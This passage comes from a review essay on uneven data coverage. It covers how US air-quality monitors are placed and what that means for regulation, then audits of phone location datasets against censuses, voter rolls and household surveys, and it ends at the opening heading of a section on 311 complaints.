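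Kelly and colleagues caution that this raw comparison does not adjust for population. That adjustment probably explains little of the reversal for particulate matter, because populations were similar, with a median of 1,256 residents in block groups with a monitor in range and 1,248 in those without. The model's spatial term probably explains more. It allows neighboring block groups to have similar numbers of monitors for reasons unrelated to race, so the model largely compares areas with their neighbors instead of comparing cities with farmland.

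For example, suppose a city has 60 mostly minority block groups, each in range of 9 monitors, and 40 mostly white ones, each in range of 10. A rural region has 10 mostly minority block groups, each in range of 1 monitor, and 90 mostly white ones, each in range of 2. In both places, the minority block groups are in range of one fewer monitor than the white ones. But when the two places are combined, minority block groups average 7.9 monitors and white ones 4.5, because most of the minority block groups are in the city.

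The combined comparison helps show whether a national dataset includes enough readings from minority areas, while the local one helps show whether agencies treat neighborhoods within their territory alike.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Two neighborhoods can both be 2 kilometers from the nearest monitor, even if one has only that monitor nearby and the other has five. By Kelly and colleagues' definition, 86 percent of block groups had at least one particulate monitor in range, so their result is mostly about how many monitors an area has, rather than whether it has any.

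The studies' results also differ partly because they covered different pollutants and places. Several of the largest gaps Kelly and colleagues found were for sulfur dioxide and lead. Haskell-Craig and colleagues did not examine those pollutants, and they left out Hawaii, where many Pacific Islanders live. These differences are not the full explanation, because Kelly and colleagues also found gaps for particulate matter and for groups who live mostly in the contiguous 48 states.

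Controlling for pollution seems unlikely to explain why the two studies conflict. Haskell-Craig and colleagues compare tracts with similar pollution, while Kelly and colleagues do not. If agencies put monitors where the air is dirty, and minority neighborhoods have dirtier air, then ignoring pollution should make those neighborhoods look better monitored. Yet Kelly and colleagues found them worse monitored. Controlling for race and poverty at the same time doesn't explain the conflict either, because Haskell-Craig and colleagues got similar results when they considered each one separately.

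Spatial scale is a more plausible explanation. Kelly and colleagues use block groups, which are smaller than tracts, and circles with radii from 100 meters to hundreds of kilometers. Two adjacent block groups can fall on opposite sides of a circle's edge, so their counts differ even though their distances are nearly the same.

Other research has produced mixed results. *A Systematic Literature Review Assessing the Inequities in Air Quality Monitor Placement* (2025) covers seven studies and reports that five found low-income or minority communities underrepresented. One did not examine demographics. The remaining study, by Bell and Ebisu, instead found that tracts with monitors for the chemical components of PM2.5 were more likely to be poor and majority Black. Agencies tend to put these specialized monitors where they expect high pollution. The review's count overstates the agreement because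 it leaves out two studies. Its search ended a month before Haskell-Craig and colleagues published, and it omits a 2024 study by Pedde and Adar, which, according to Haskell-Craig and colleagues, found little or no racial difference in how well the monitoring sites represent the population.

### Counties with no monitor at all

*Identifying air quality monitoring deserts in the United States* (2025) found that 1,848 counties, 58.8 percent of the total, had no active monitoring site. These counties contain more than 50 million people, 15.3 percent of the population, and are concentrated in the Midwest and the South. Rural counties and those with larger minority populations were more likely to have no monitor.

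Counties are a crude unit for measuring sensor deserts. A county with one monitor counts as covered throughout, even if the monitor is far from most residents. Haskell-Craig and colleagues calculate that in counties with a PM2.5 monitor, the average rural tract is still 34 kilometers from the nearest one in the county. Conversely, some people in counties without monitors are counted as uncovered even though they live near a monitor just across the county line. But a county count fits the regulatory system better than distance does, because the EPA usually judges compliance for whole counties or groups of counties.

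### Distance is not exposure

None of these location studies measures what people breathe. Someone can live close to a monitor but upwind of the factory beside it, or live far from any monitor and breathe clean air. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that areas with few monitors may have better or worse air than others. Haskell-Craig and colleagues use straight-line distance to measure how well a monitor represents a tract, which ignores mountains, ravines and wind. They also note that reducing pollution at a monitor may not reduce it in nearby tracts.

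Researchers can estimate pollution where there are no monitors by combining satellite images, weather or emissions models, and ground readings. These estimates suggest that air pollution is a problem in some places far from monitors. Tracts in Seminole County, Georgia, and Hidalgo County, Texas, lie 150 and 72 kilometers from the nearest PM2.5 monitor. Their estimated annual concentrations are 7.5 and 9 micrograms per cubic meter (µg/m³), compared with the current national limit of 9, and more than 30 percent of their residents are poor.

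However, the estimates still depend on the monitors, because researchers use monitor readings to calibrate them. They are also hardest to check where researchers need them most. Haskell-Craig and colleagues cite a comparison of six national models that largely agreed in cities but varied more in rural areas. In Undark's *States May Seek to Hide Air Pollution From EPA, Experts Suggest* (2022), Meredith Fowlie, an economist who has studied the satellite data, calls the estimates "informed guesses coming out of a very challenging prediction exercise."

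### From a monitor reading to cleaner air

The placement of air quality monitors affects which areas are legally required to clean their air, as Fowlie, Rubin and Walker (2019) explain in *Bringing Satellite-Based Air Quality Estimates Down to Earth*. The EPA averages each monitor's annual PM2.5 readings over three years. If the average at any monitor exceeds the limit, the agency classifies the surrounding area, usually the county, as being in "nonattainment." The area must then take steps to reduce pollution, such as making large polluters install control equipment. The EPA also sets a limit for 24-hour readings. A hotspot with no monitor cannot trigger these requirements because it produces no readings.

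Regulation seems to reduce pollution where it applies. Haskell-Craig and colleagues cite an estimate from Sullivan and Krupnick's *Using Satellite Data to Fill the Gaps* (2018) that PM2.5 fell by 0.47 to 2.77 µg/m³ over three years in counties whose monitors recorded high pollution. That drop is 5 to 31 percent of the current limit. Sullivan and Krupnick also used satellite data to calculate that 24.4 million people lived in areas that exceeded the limit but were officially classified as meeting it. If those areas had reduced pollution as quickly as areas officially classified as exceeding the limit, 5,452 fewer people would have died prematurely. The 24.4 million people were spread across 54 counties, according to *New Satellite Data*, a summary from Resources for the Future, the research institute where Sullivan and Krupnick worked. The figure probably includes many people whose own neighborhoods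 met the limit.

The limit was 12 µg/m³ at the time, and the EPA lowered it to 9 in 2024. Wang and colleagues tested the network against the new limit using modeled concentrations for 2017 to 2019. They found 89 urban areas with at least three tracts above 9. In 39 of these areas, home to about 20 million people, no tract above the limit had a monitor. The tracts above the limit had 44 million residents, of whom 2.8 million lived where the network would miss the violation.

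People of color made up 50 percent of residents in the missed hotspots, compared with 42 percent of the population, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the gaps fall disproportionately on minorities. But people of color also made up 68 percent of residents in the hotspots that the network caught. By these figures, the network missed about 5 percent of the people of color who lived in hotspots and 10 percent of the white people who did. People of color were still more likely to live in a missed hotspot, at about 1 in 100 compared with 1 in 130 white people, because a much larger share of them lived in hotspots.

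The income pattern is different. People in low-income tracts made up 28 percent of residents in the hotspots the network detected and 39 percent in those it missed. The network therefore missed about 9 percent of hotspot residents in low-income tracts and 5 percent of those elsewhere.

Many of the missed violations are also small. Missed hotspots averaged 9.2 µg/m³, only 0.2 above the limit, while the model's typical error at places with monitors was around 15 percent. Averaging over three years reduces that error, and Wang and colleagues got similar totals with other years and another dataset. The total is therefore more reliable than the classification of any single tract.

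Sherri Hunt, an atmospheric chemist at the EPA, told the science magazine Eos in 2024 that the network reflected the previous limit and that the agency expected to change the network. She said it was meant to measure pollution across the country, and that finding the sources of unequal exposure would require other methods. The readings understate inequality. Wang and colleagues estimate that people of color breathe air with 6.1 percent more PM2.5 than the population average, but the gap is only 4.3 percent in tracts around monitors.

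### Regulating places that are already clean

The county-wide rule also produces errors in the other direction, when a high reading at one monitor puts a whole county under regulation. Fowlie, Rubin and Walker compared two satellite datasets with the EPA's classifications from 2005, when the limit was 15 µg/m³. Between 11 and 14 percent of the population lived in places that appeared to meet the limit but were in nonattainment counties. Only 0.4 to 2 percent lived in places that appeared to exceed the limit but were not in nonattainment.

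This "over-regulation" probably saved lives, because researchers have found no level below which PM2.5 is harmless. Using one dataset and a high estimate of the health risk, Fowlie and colleagues calculated that cutting PM2.5 by 1 µg/m³ would prevent 1,982 deaths a year in the over-regulated places and 335 in the missed ones. They conclude that replacing the county rule with detailed satellite maps would not necessarily improve health. Under the county rule, people can also benefit from a monitor many kilometers away if it is in their county and records a violation.

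These numbers are very uncertain. When Fowlie and colleagues allowed for prediction error in the same dataset, the estimated number of people living in areas with missed violations ranged from 0.3 million to 128 million. Satellite estimates also tend to be too low where pollution is high, so some areas with real violations would appear over-regulated.

### The next round of classifications

The EPA has yet to apply the 2024 limit. A federal appeals court upheld the limit in June 2026, after the agency had asked the court to strike it down (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). The following month, another court ordered the EPA to name the areas in violation by February 6, 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026).

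The agency will have to rely mostly on its existing monitors for these classifications, because even well-chosen new sites would come too late to affect them. Eos reported that any added or relocated sites must be running by 2027, but a monitor that starts in January 2027 will not have three full years of readings until the end of 2029.

### Do agencies avoid hotspots?

State and local agencies choose the monitoring sites and also bear the consequences of a high reading, so they have a reason to keep monitors away from pollution. Grainger and Schreiber (2019) looked for signs of this in *Discrimination in Ambient Air Pollution Monitoring?*. They divided the country into small grid cells and compared new monitoring sites from 2005 to 2015 with satellite estimates of nitrogen dioxide.

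In counties that violated pollution limits, new monitors tended to go to the more polluted cells, as enforcement requires. In counties that met the limits, this tendency was weaker where many residents were not white. Grainger and Schreiber's coefficients imply that in those counties, an increase of one standard deviation in nitrogen dioxide raised a cell's chance of getting a state or local monitor by 0.21 percentage points if the cell was 90 percent white, but by 0.09 points if it was 20 percent white. The racial pattern was reversed in counties that violated the limits, where the increases were 0.19 points for a cell that was 90 percent white and 0.64 points for one that was 20 percent white.

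This fits the theory that agencies with a clean record avoid finding violations, especially in minority neighborhoods, but chemistry may also explain some of the siting. The monitors in the sample measured ozone, which often peaks downwind of the traffic and industry that emit nitrogen dioxide. A good ozone site may therefore be some distance from the nitrogen dioxide hotspot. Chemistry alone would not explain why the two groups of counties behaved differently, but they may differ in other ways, such as their mix of pollution sources.

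In the same regressions, cells with more Black residents or more poverty were more likely to have a monitor, other things being equal, so agencies were not avoiding Black or poor areas in general. The 2025 literature review says that Grainger and Schreiber found low-income and minority communities less likely to be covered, which does not match these coefficients. Their evidence supports a narrower claim of discrimination, about how agencies respond to pollution in different neighborhoods.

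Polluters can also exploit the periods when monitors are off. Haskell-Craig and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zou, which found that air quality was worse on days when monitors were not recording. All lead monitors and 42 percent of particulate monitors record only intermittently, according to Kelly and colleagues. A neighborhood next to an intermittent monitor counts as covered in every location study, although the monitor misses some of the pollution there.

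### Sensors that residents buy

Anyone can buy a PurpleAir, an internet-connected particle sensor that costs about $250, and share its readings on a public map. These sensors could fill the gaps between official monitors, but Sun, Mousavi and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic Disparities of Low-Cost Air Quality Sensors in California, 2017–2020*, found fewer of them in California tracts with lower socioeconomic status, more minority residents or higher PM2.5. Many of the installed sensors were not working at any given time, especially in disadvantaged communities, so a map of sensor locations alone would understate the inequality.

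*PurpleAir Sensor Deployment Trends and Uncertainties*, by Chung and Rohr (2026), covers the whole country. Of 17,474 outdoor sensors that shared data publicly between 2016 and 2025, more than 12,000 were in the West. California had 7,138 and Mississippi had 10. California has about 13 times as many people as Mississippi, so it had roughly 50 times as many sensors per resident.

Chung and Rohr found that 59 percent of the sensors had first and last appeared on the network more than three years apart. That span is long enough for the EPA's three-year averages, but it includes any gaps in the data, so a sensor that worked for a week in 2020 and a week in 2024 would count as lasting four years. They found very few sensors with at least 75 percent of the expected readings over three years.

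The EPA does not use these sensors to decide which areas violate the limits, and Hunt told Eos that the agency was unlikely to add them to the official network, whose data must meet strict standards. But it does include them in its Fire and Smoke Map, which people check during wildfires. Uneven coverage therefore has little direct effect on regulation, but it can leave some neighborhoods with less detailed smoke information.

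People who live near a sensor may also not use its data. *How IoT Enables the Protective Action Decision Model* (Clark and Bashar, 2026) reports a survey of 1,200 Oregon residents about the state's 2020 wildfires. More than 72 percent had used neither PurpleAir's website nor AirNow, a government site that shows both private and official readings. Spanish speakers were more likely than others to have used the sites, although earlier research by Clark found more private sensors in wealthier areas with more white residents. The higher use among Spanish speakers may partly reflect recruitment, because most of them were recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads, which favor people who already get information online.

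### Networks that measure more than air

In *The sensor desert quandary*, Robinson and Franklin (2021) examined two multi-purpose sensor networks, Newcastle's Urban Observatory in England and Chicago's Array of Things. They combined the public locations of the sensors with census-type data on small areas to find out which residents lived in sensor deserts. They found that coverage in both cities was uneven, geographically and socially.

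Newcastle's network also shows why sensor counts can mislead. The observatory treats each data stream as a separate sensor, so a box that measures several pollutants counts several times, as does a camera that counts people along several lines in its view. A street with one such box can therefore appear better covered than a street with two boxes that each measure one pollutant.

Whom a sensor represents also depends on what it measures. An air monitor measures the air nearby residents breathe at home, while a camera that counts pedestrians on a shopping street records everyone who walks past, many of whom live elsewhere. The income or age of people living near the camera is therefore a poor guide to whom it records. A network could cover the same residents' air well but none of their travel, so a city using it to plan a service needs to map coverage separately for each kind of measurement.

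## Audits of phone location data against censuses, surveys and voter rolls

Unlike fixed sensors, phones move with their users, so a map of devices does not reveal whom phone data miss. Researchers instead audit the data against a benchmark, a separate record of the same population. A census counts the residents of an area, a voter roll lists who went to a particular building on a particular day, and a household survey can record how people without phones travel. The benchmark problem is less severe here than for 311 reports because these records come close to the true number of people.

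### Devices divided by residents

The simplest audit divides the number of devices whose inferred home is in an area by the area's census population. The result is the area's coverage, c, and researchers call b = 1 − c its coverage bias.

Suppose a city has three districts with 10,000 residents each, and a phone dataset contains 1,400 devices from the first, 1,400 from the second and 200 from the third. Coverage is 14, 14 and 2 percent, so b, which is one minus coverage, is 0.86, 0.86 and 0.98. If the city divided 30 buses in proportion to devices, the districts would get 14, 14 and 2. The third district would get a seventh as many buses as each of the others, although its b is only 0.12 higher. As with 311 reports, the distortion comes from the variation in coverage. If b were equally high in all three districts, each would get 10 buses.

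Cabrera and Rowe (2025) compared four datasets with the 2021 UK census in *A systematic machine learning approach to measure and assess biases*, later published in Royal Society Open Science as *Making hidden biases visible in population location data from mobile phones*. Facebook covered between about 2 and 14 percent of residents, depending on the local authority district. Twitter covered less than 1 percent in most districts but 15 percent in the City of London, a financial center with so few residents that even a small number of overnight visitors can inflate the figure. The other two datasets each combined data from many apps. One, from a company that Cabrera and Rowe could not name, covered 8 percent of residents in its best-covered districts, and the other, from Locomizer, covered about 2 percent.

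The unnamed company collects data from about 26 percent of UK smartphones. In a week of its data, Cabrera and Rowe could infer a home for only 1.5 million devices, or roughly 2 percent of the population. They required each device to have at least two records at night, with more than half of them in one place. Most devices probably had too few records to qualify.

All four datasets include far more people than the main national surveys, which reach only a few people per thousand. But survey organizations choose respondents to resemble the population, and nobody does this for phone data, so a small survey can be more representative than a large phone dataset.

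Cabrera and Rowe also trained a machine-learning model to predict each district's coverage from its census characteristics. Facebook tended to cover a district better if more of its residents lived in rural areas or had routine jobs. The unnamed company's coverage tended to be lower in both kinds of district. A government that switched from one source to the other would therefore neglect different places. Cabrera and Rowe conclude that pooling many apps does not necessarily reduce bias, since more apps help only if they reach people whom the existing ones miss.

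### Uneven and clustered coverage in Mexico

A team that included Cabrera and Rowe then applied the method to all 2,478 municipalities in Mexico. *One country, multiple portraits* compares Facebook with Veraset, a company that pools data from many apps, using the 2020 census as the benchmark. Facebook's coverage was 10 to 100 times higher, and also more even.

The study measures how even coverage is with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every municipality has the same coverage and approaches 1 if almost all the devices are in a few places. The coefficient is 0.12 for Facebook's data and 0.28 for Veraset's. In a country with only two municipalities of equal size, one would have 1.6 times the coverage of the other in Facebook's data and 3.5 times in Veraset's. Veraset's coverage is higher in large municipalities. The fitted relationship implies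 that a municipality with ten times the population of another has about 2.2 times the coverage. Facebook's coverage hardly changes with size.

A second measure, Moran's I, captures whether neighboring areas have similar bias:

I = (n / Σw_ij) × Σw_ij(b_i − b̄)(b_j − b̄) / Σ(b_i − b̄)²

Here n is the number of municipalities, b̄ is their average bias, and w_ij is a weight that is zero unless municipalities i and j touch. The weights for each municipality add up to 1, so I is the slope of the line relating a municipality's bias to the average bias of its neighbors. It is close to 0 if bias is scattered at random. I was 0.62 for Veraset and 0.28 for Facebook. In the Veraset data, if a municipality's bias is one point above the national average, its neighbors' bias tends to be about 0.6 points above that average.

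Clustering makes errors harder to average out. If ten municipalities along a bus corridor all have low coverage, a planner who adds up their trips will underestimate travel along the whole corridor. If coverage were more mixed, too many devices in one municipality might offset too few in the next. This risk seems smaller in the UK, where Cabrera and Rowe found only weak clustering between districts.

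Wealth also mattered more for coverage in Mexico. Veraset covered municipalities better if they had more internet access, higher incomes, more education and more cars. Facebook's coverage depended more on population size and age mix.

### A close match in Glasgow

Evidence from Glasgow is more reassuring. In *Assessing the socio-demographic representativeness of mobile phone application data*, Sinclair, Maadi and colleagues (2023) audited two commercial datasets, Huq and Tamoco, for 2019 to 2021 in a study area with 1.8 million residents. Both datasets combine GPS positions from many apps.

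Sinclair and colleagues identified users' homes using only night-time positions inside residential buildings, to avoid mistaking workplaces for homes. Without this restriction, about 6 percent of users in 2020 appeared to live in mainly non-residential places, such as shopping or industrial areas, where only 1.1 percent of the population lives. The restriction reduced this share to 1.5 percent in the Huq data and 1.0 percent in the Tamoco data.

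Sinclair and colleagues then grouped neighborhoods by deprivation, using an official index that covers income, health, crime and other conditions. Each group's share of users was close to its share of the population. The most deprived fifth had slightly too many users in some years and slightly too few in others. Across the deprivation groups in eight council areas, the average error was 1.8 percentage points for Huq and 1.3 for Tamoco. It was 2.1 points for the Scottish Household Survey, which planners use to study travel, although the researchers did not apply the weights that normally correct the survey for age and sex. Both phone datasets slightly under-recorded neighborhoods of poorer pensioners, which had 9.9 percent of the population but 8.6 percent of Huq's users and 8.8 percent of Tamoco's.

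The app users in a poor neighborhood could still be its better-off residents. Sinclair and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely to explain the match. If the apps recorded richer people more often everywhere, richer neighborhoods would have higher coverage, and in Glasgow they did not. The argument is probably weaker for age, because old and young people are more likely to share a neighborhood than rich and poor people are.

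The close match holds for broad groups of neighborhoods but not for each neighborhood. Across 417 small areas, the correlation between the number of users and the number of adults was only about 0.6 to 0.7. Sinclair and colleagues inferred a home for only 20 to 37 percent of users, depending on the dataset and year. The rest included visitors and people who produced little data, and their home neighborhoods are unknown.

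All of these audits compare where people live, but a bus planner needs to know who travels. Liu, Holme and colleagues (2024), in *Nonrepresentativeness of Human Mobility Data and its Impact on Modeling Dynamics*, studied trips between Chinese cities in early 2020 with data from 318 million phone users. People in their 20s and 30s made up 59 percent of adult travelers but 36 percent of adults. People aged 60 or over made up about 5 percent of travelers but 24 percent of adults. The low share of older travelers could mean that the phone data missed most of them, or that many older people stayed at home. An analyst would need a separate count of who made a trip to tell the difference.

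### Voter rolls as a record of visits

Public election records in the United States can be used to check phone location data because they show who voted and often include each voter's age and race. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020) used North Carolina's 2018 general election to audit SafeGraph, a company whose data then came from about 47 million US devices. SafeGraph published the number of visits to individual places, such as shops and churches, but no information about the visitors.

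Coston and colleagues first worked out how many people had visited each polling place, using North Carolina records that separate people who voted in person on election day from those who voted early or by mail. Each voter belongs to a precinct, and each precinct has a polling place, which the researchers matched to a location in SafeGraph's data. This left 539,607 voters at 558 polling places, about a fifth of the state's total. These voters closely resembled all election-day voters in age and race.

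They then had to separate voters from everyone else in the building, since a community center or church may have other visitors on election day. They estimated the ordinary traffic by averaging the day before and the day after:

coverage = (devices on election day − average devices on the two adjacent days) / voters

For example, if SafeGraph recorded 8 devices on Monday, 30 on election day and 12 on Wednesday, subtracting the Monday-Wednesday average of 10 would leave an estimated 20 devices belonging to voters. With 1,000 voters, coverage would be 2 percent. This adjustment failed at schools, where holidays and sports events make traffic too irregular, so Coston and colleagues left schools out.

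Coverage tended to be lower at polling places where more voters were over 65 (rank correlation −0.14) and where more were not white (−0.11). Both relationships are weak, since rank correlations run from −1 to 1. Coverage was lowest at polling places with many older, non-white voters and highest at those with many younger, white ones.

The buildings used as polling places could still explain the pattern. If older people tended to vote at quiet fire stations and younger people at busy community centers, errors in estimating ordinary traffic could create a false link with age. Coston and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for 40 other weekdays in October and November, as if the same people had voted on those days. If the buildings were the cause, ordinary days should show a similar pattern. But for both age and race, the correlation was more negative on election day than on any of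 the other 40 days. For each, this would happen by chance about once in 41 tries. When they analyzed age and race together, election day still ranked lowest of the 41 days for age and second lowest for race.

This test cannot rule out a problem that occurs only on election day, such as some buildings closing to other visitors. It is also reliable only if older and non-white voters were no more likely than others to leave their phones at home just for that trip. Coston and colleagues consider both problems unlikely. Their result is about places, so it does not directly show that SafeGraph missed older or non-white individuals.

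SafeGraph's data could show that polling places in general were busy, but the estimates for individual polling places were very imprecise. Places with about 20 extra devices on election day had anywhere from 300 to 2,300 voters.

### What the missing visits would do to an allocation

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several cities used SafeGraph's data in their response. Coston and colleagues simulated how gaps in the data's coverage could affect decisions about that response. They divided the polling places into four groups, splitting them at the median share of voters over 65 and the median share who were not white. They then compared distributing supplies such as masks in proportion to the visits SafeGraph recorded with distributing them in proportion to the actual number of voters.

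| Polling places | Share by SafeGraph visits | Share by actual voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, more white | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, less white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, more white | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

Out of 1,000 masks, the older, less white places would get about 130 instead of 210. Only the first and last differences in the table are statistically significant. The older, more white places would gain slightly, so an audit of age alone would understate the loss at the older, less white ones.

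Coston and colleagues also considered placing mobile testing sites at the busiest locations. For every additional percentage point of voters over 65, a polling place ranked about five places too low among the 558. A 10-point difference would therefore put it almost 50 places too low, and it could easily miss out on a testing site.

No agency distributed masks this way, and the exercise does not show that the CDC or any city made a wrong decision. Its "correct" allocation is also based on the number of people present, although older people needed more protection from the virus, so allocating masks by phone data would do more harm than the table suggests. The result covers one vendor, SafeGraph, in one state on one day in November 2018, and the company's mix of users has changed considerably since then.

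### Surveys that include people without phones

A voter roll covers people with and without phones, but only for one trip. Household surveys can ask both groups about their travel over months or years. Hosner, Strain-Fajth and Lefebvre (2025), in *Bias estimates for MPD-derived mobility statistics in low-and middle-income countries*, used surveys from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Haiti and Ghana to estimate the error that would come from observing only phone users:

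bias = average among phone users − average among all respondents

Phone users generally moved more than people without phones. In Ghana, 50.9 percent of phone users had at some point moved to another part of the country, compared with 34.7 percent of people without phones. The figures were 51.3 and 38.3 percent in Haiti, and 42.9 and 40.1 percent in the DRC. Across the three countries, phone users were more mobile on 13 of 15 measures, and 12 of these differences remained after Hosner and colleagues adjusted for region and demographics.

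The bias equals the share of people without phones multiplied by the gap between people with and without phones. With Ghana's gap of 16.2 percentage points, the bias would be 1.6 points if 10 percent of people had no phone and 6.5 points if 40 percent had none. A national figure can therefore be nearly right while figures for districts with few phones are far off.

Hosner and colleagues found this pattern in Ghana. Across five measures of mobility, the bias ranged from −1 to +18 percentage points in 16 regions and from −6 to +31 in 177 districts. Some of the wider range for districts is probably due to chance, since the survey's roughly 31,000 respondents averaged only about 174 per district. The surveys cannot measure the further errors that arise when an operator serves only some phone users or records them only when they call.

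Bias in phone ownership does not always distort travel estimates much. *The impact of biases in mobile phone ownership*, by Wesolowski, Eagle and colleagues, combined a survey with call records from nearly 15 million people in Kenya and found that mobility estimates were fairly robust to large differences in ownership. The type of phone can also matter. *Assessing Bias in Smartphone Mobility Estimates in Low Income Countries*, by Milusheva, Björkegren and Viotti, found that estimates from smartphones in Uganda differed by as much as 40 percent from estimates based on the more common basic phones. App-based location data would include only smartphone owners, who, according to a World Bank blog post on the Ugandan data, were wealthier, better educated and more likely to live in dense urban areas.

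### How much data each person produces

Even if a dataset includes the same share of every group, a few heavy users can generate most of its records. This data-generation bias matters little when analysts count each device once, as in the census audits, but it distorts trip counts.

den Nijs and colleagues measured it in the ten largest US cities, using about 2 million smartphone users in April 2019. In New York, 20 percent of users produced about 60 percent of the data. The average user in that group therefore produced six times as much as the average of the rest. The Gini coefficient was 0.54, almost the same as for the city's income, and in Philadelphia data were more unequal than income.

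The heaviest and lightest users also traveled in different places. In New York, the heaviest users made relatively fewer trips in Manhattan and more in Staten Island than the lightest users did. A transit agency that counted recorded trips would therefore overestimate travel demand in Staten Island relative to Manhattan.

Demographics explain part of the difference. Den Nijs and colleagues modeled how much data the median user in each census tract produced. In all ten cities, this amount was lower in tracts with more poverty or more Black residents, but the size of the effect varied. In the most affected tracts, a high share of Black residents was associated with 16.4 percent less data in Los Angeles and 1.4 percent less in San Jose. The effect of education was negative in some cities and positive in others. Tracts with many college graduates produced up to 7 percent less data in New York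 and up to 24.6 percent more in San Antonio.

These differences between tracts are much smaller than the sixfold difference between users, so most of the inequality must be between people who live in similar areas. A model trained on one city generally performed worse in another, and combining nine cities to predict the tenth seldom did better than using the best single city. Demographic patterns from one city are therefore a weak basis for estimating bias elsewhere.

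The inequality is similar in call records from poorer countries. Schlosser and colleagues divided phone users in Sierra Leone, the DRC and Iraq into five equal groups by how much they spent on airtime. The top fifth made about half of all recorded trips and the bottom fifth less than 5 percent. In Sierra Leone, the top fifth made 589 million recorded trips and the bottom fifth made 47 million. Part of this gap comes from the method, because airtime spending reflects phone use.

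The lightest users also had trips recorded on fewer routes. In Sierra Leone, the data showed the bottom fifth of users traveling on 452 routes between or within districts, compared with 1,610 for the top fifth. A planner relying on this data would see no demand from the poorest users on most of the routes that the richest used. Some of the poorest users may never have traveled those routes, but others may have done so without using their phones.

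### Small counts and opt-outs

Like Flowminder, Meta removes small counts to protect privacy. It drops any count below 10 users from Facebook's population data, adds random noise, and smooths the numbers across neighboring map tiles. *One country, multiple portraits* warns that these steps can leave thinly populated areas under-represented.

For example, suppose two districts each have 3,000 residents and 2 percent coverage. In the first, everyone lives in a town that fits in one map tile, so the company publishes a count of 60 users. In the second, residents live in ten villages of 300, each in its own tile. Each village has only 6 users, so the company deletes all ten counts and the district's published coverage is zero. At 14 percent coverage, each village would have 42 users and stay in the data.

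To appear in the data, a tile needs a population of roughly the minimum count divided by coverage. With a minimum of 10, that is about 71 residents at 14 percent coverage and 500 at 2 percent. The rule removes the most people in places where coverage is already low, and an analyst who reads the blank tiles as zeros will conclude that they are empty.

Breaking the data down by group makes the problem worse. If 32 younger people and 8 older people travel a route, a combined table shows 40 travelers, but a table by age shows only the 32 younger ones. The combined table includes the older travelers without showing how many there are, so a planner cannot use either table to check whether the route serves them.

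Opt-outs reduce the counts further. If a third of users refuse to share their location, a group of 30 in a tile shrinks to 20 and stays in the data, but a group of 12 shrinks to 8 and disappears from it. Small groups can therefore be missing even if their members are no more likely than others to opt out.

None of these audits measures how much opt-outs contribute to the gaps, partly because the companies rarely disclose which apps supply their data. SafeGraph, Huq and Tamoco also leave out users under 16, so their data would be a poor basis for planning school buses.

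### One vendor over five years

An audit can also go out of date. Li, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the bias of mobile location data across spatial scales*, compared SafeGraph's data for 2018 to 2022 with US census estimates. They assumed that the devices in each census block group had the same demographics as its residents, then calculated

bias = group's share of devices / group's share of population − 1

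The table gives the median bias across states.

| Group | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black residents | +8.8% | −4.6% | −7.1% |
| Hispanic residents | +2.5% | −5.8% | −2.2% |
| People over 65 | −1.0% | +1.9% | +2.4% |
| Adults with a graduate degree | +1.0% | +1.3% | −4.5% |
| Households with income under $20,000 | +2.3% | −3.6% | +1.4% |

Every group in the table switched at least once between having too many devices and too few. Most of these biases were small, but individual states and counties had much larger ones. Rural areas as a whole had lower coverage than cities until late 2019 and higher coverage afterward. Total coverage was also unstable, falling from 13.4 percent in May 2022 to 4.9 percent in July, perhaps because of a disruption at a data supplier. Raw device counts for those months would therefore show a 63 percent drop unrelated to any change in how people moved.

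Li and colleagues found that in 2018 Black residents had more than their share of SafeGraph devices in the median state, while Coston and colleagues' voter-roll audit of SafeGraph data from the same year found lower coverage at North Carolina polling places with more non-white voters. These findings appear to conflict, but both can be true. North Carolina may differ from the median state, and the devices in a mostly Black block group may belong disproportionately to its other residents, which the census method cannot detect. The audits also count different phones, since a phone enters the census comparison once SafeGraph infers its home but enters the voter-roll comparison only if it also records the trip to the polls. If Black residents' phones produced less data, as den Nijs and colleagues' results from another dataset suggest, those phones could be well represented in the census comparison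 but missing from the voter-roll comparison.

Vendors often support their data with a simpler check, the correlation between device counts and population. For counties, this correlation is almost guaranteed to be high because they differ so much in size. Li and colleagues found that it was above 0.91. Suppose three counties have 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million residents, and their coverage is 15, 5 and 10 percent. The correlation between devices and residents is 0.999, although the first county has three times the coverage of the second. Census tracts are more similar in size, so a high correlation is harder to achieve. In urban tracts, population explained 65 percent of the variation in device counts in 2018, but only 38 percent in 2022.

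Income does not reliably predict the direction of bias either. In one operator's data from Santiago, Chile, the richest group made up 14.4 percent of users but 31.1 percent of residents, according to *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates using multilevel regression* (2026). A city therefore needs an audit of the dataset it plans to use, covering the same area and period, but some vendors make that impossible. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) uses data from two companies, Cuebiq and Placer.ai. The researchers compared Cuebiq's device counts with resident counts in Boston and New York census tracts and found a correlation of 0.75. Placer.ai does not release records for individual devices or disclose how it corrects for bias, so the researchers had to rely on its adjustment.

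## Estimates of which neighborhoods report problems to the city

No complete list exists of a city's potholes, cold apartments or fallen branches, so researchers who audit 311 records have to estimate how many problems residents left unreported. Some studies use an outside measure of need, such as pavement inspections. Others estimate from the reports themselves, using evidence such as how many people report the same problem or whether neighboring areas report it too.

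Earlier studies often skipped this step. Kontokosta and Hong describe one from 2014 by Cavallo, Lynch and Scull, who compared the number of reports about potholes, traffic signals and similar problems across census tracts. In New York, they found that low-income, elderly, Black and Hispanic residents were less likely to report problems. This conclusion assumes that street problems are equally common in every neighborhood. If poor neighborhoods have worse streets, the real gap in reporting is wider than the difference in counts.

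### Heating complaints in New York

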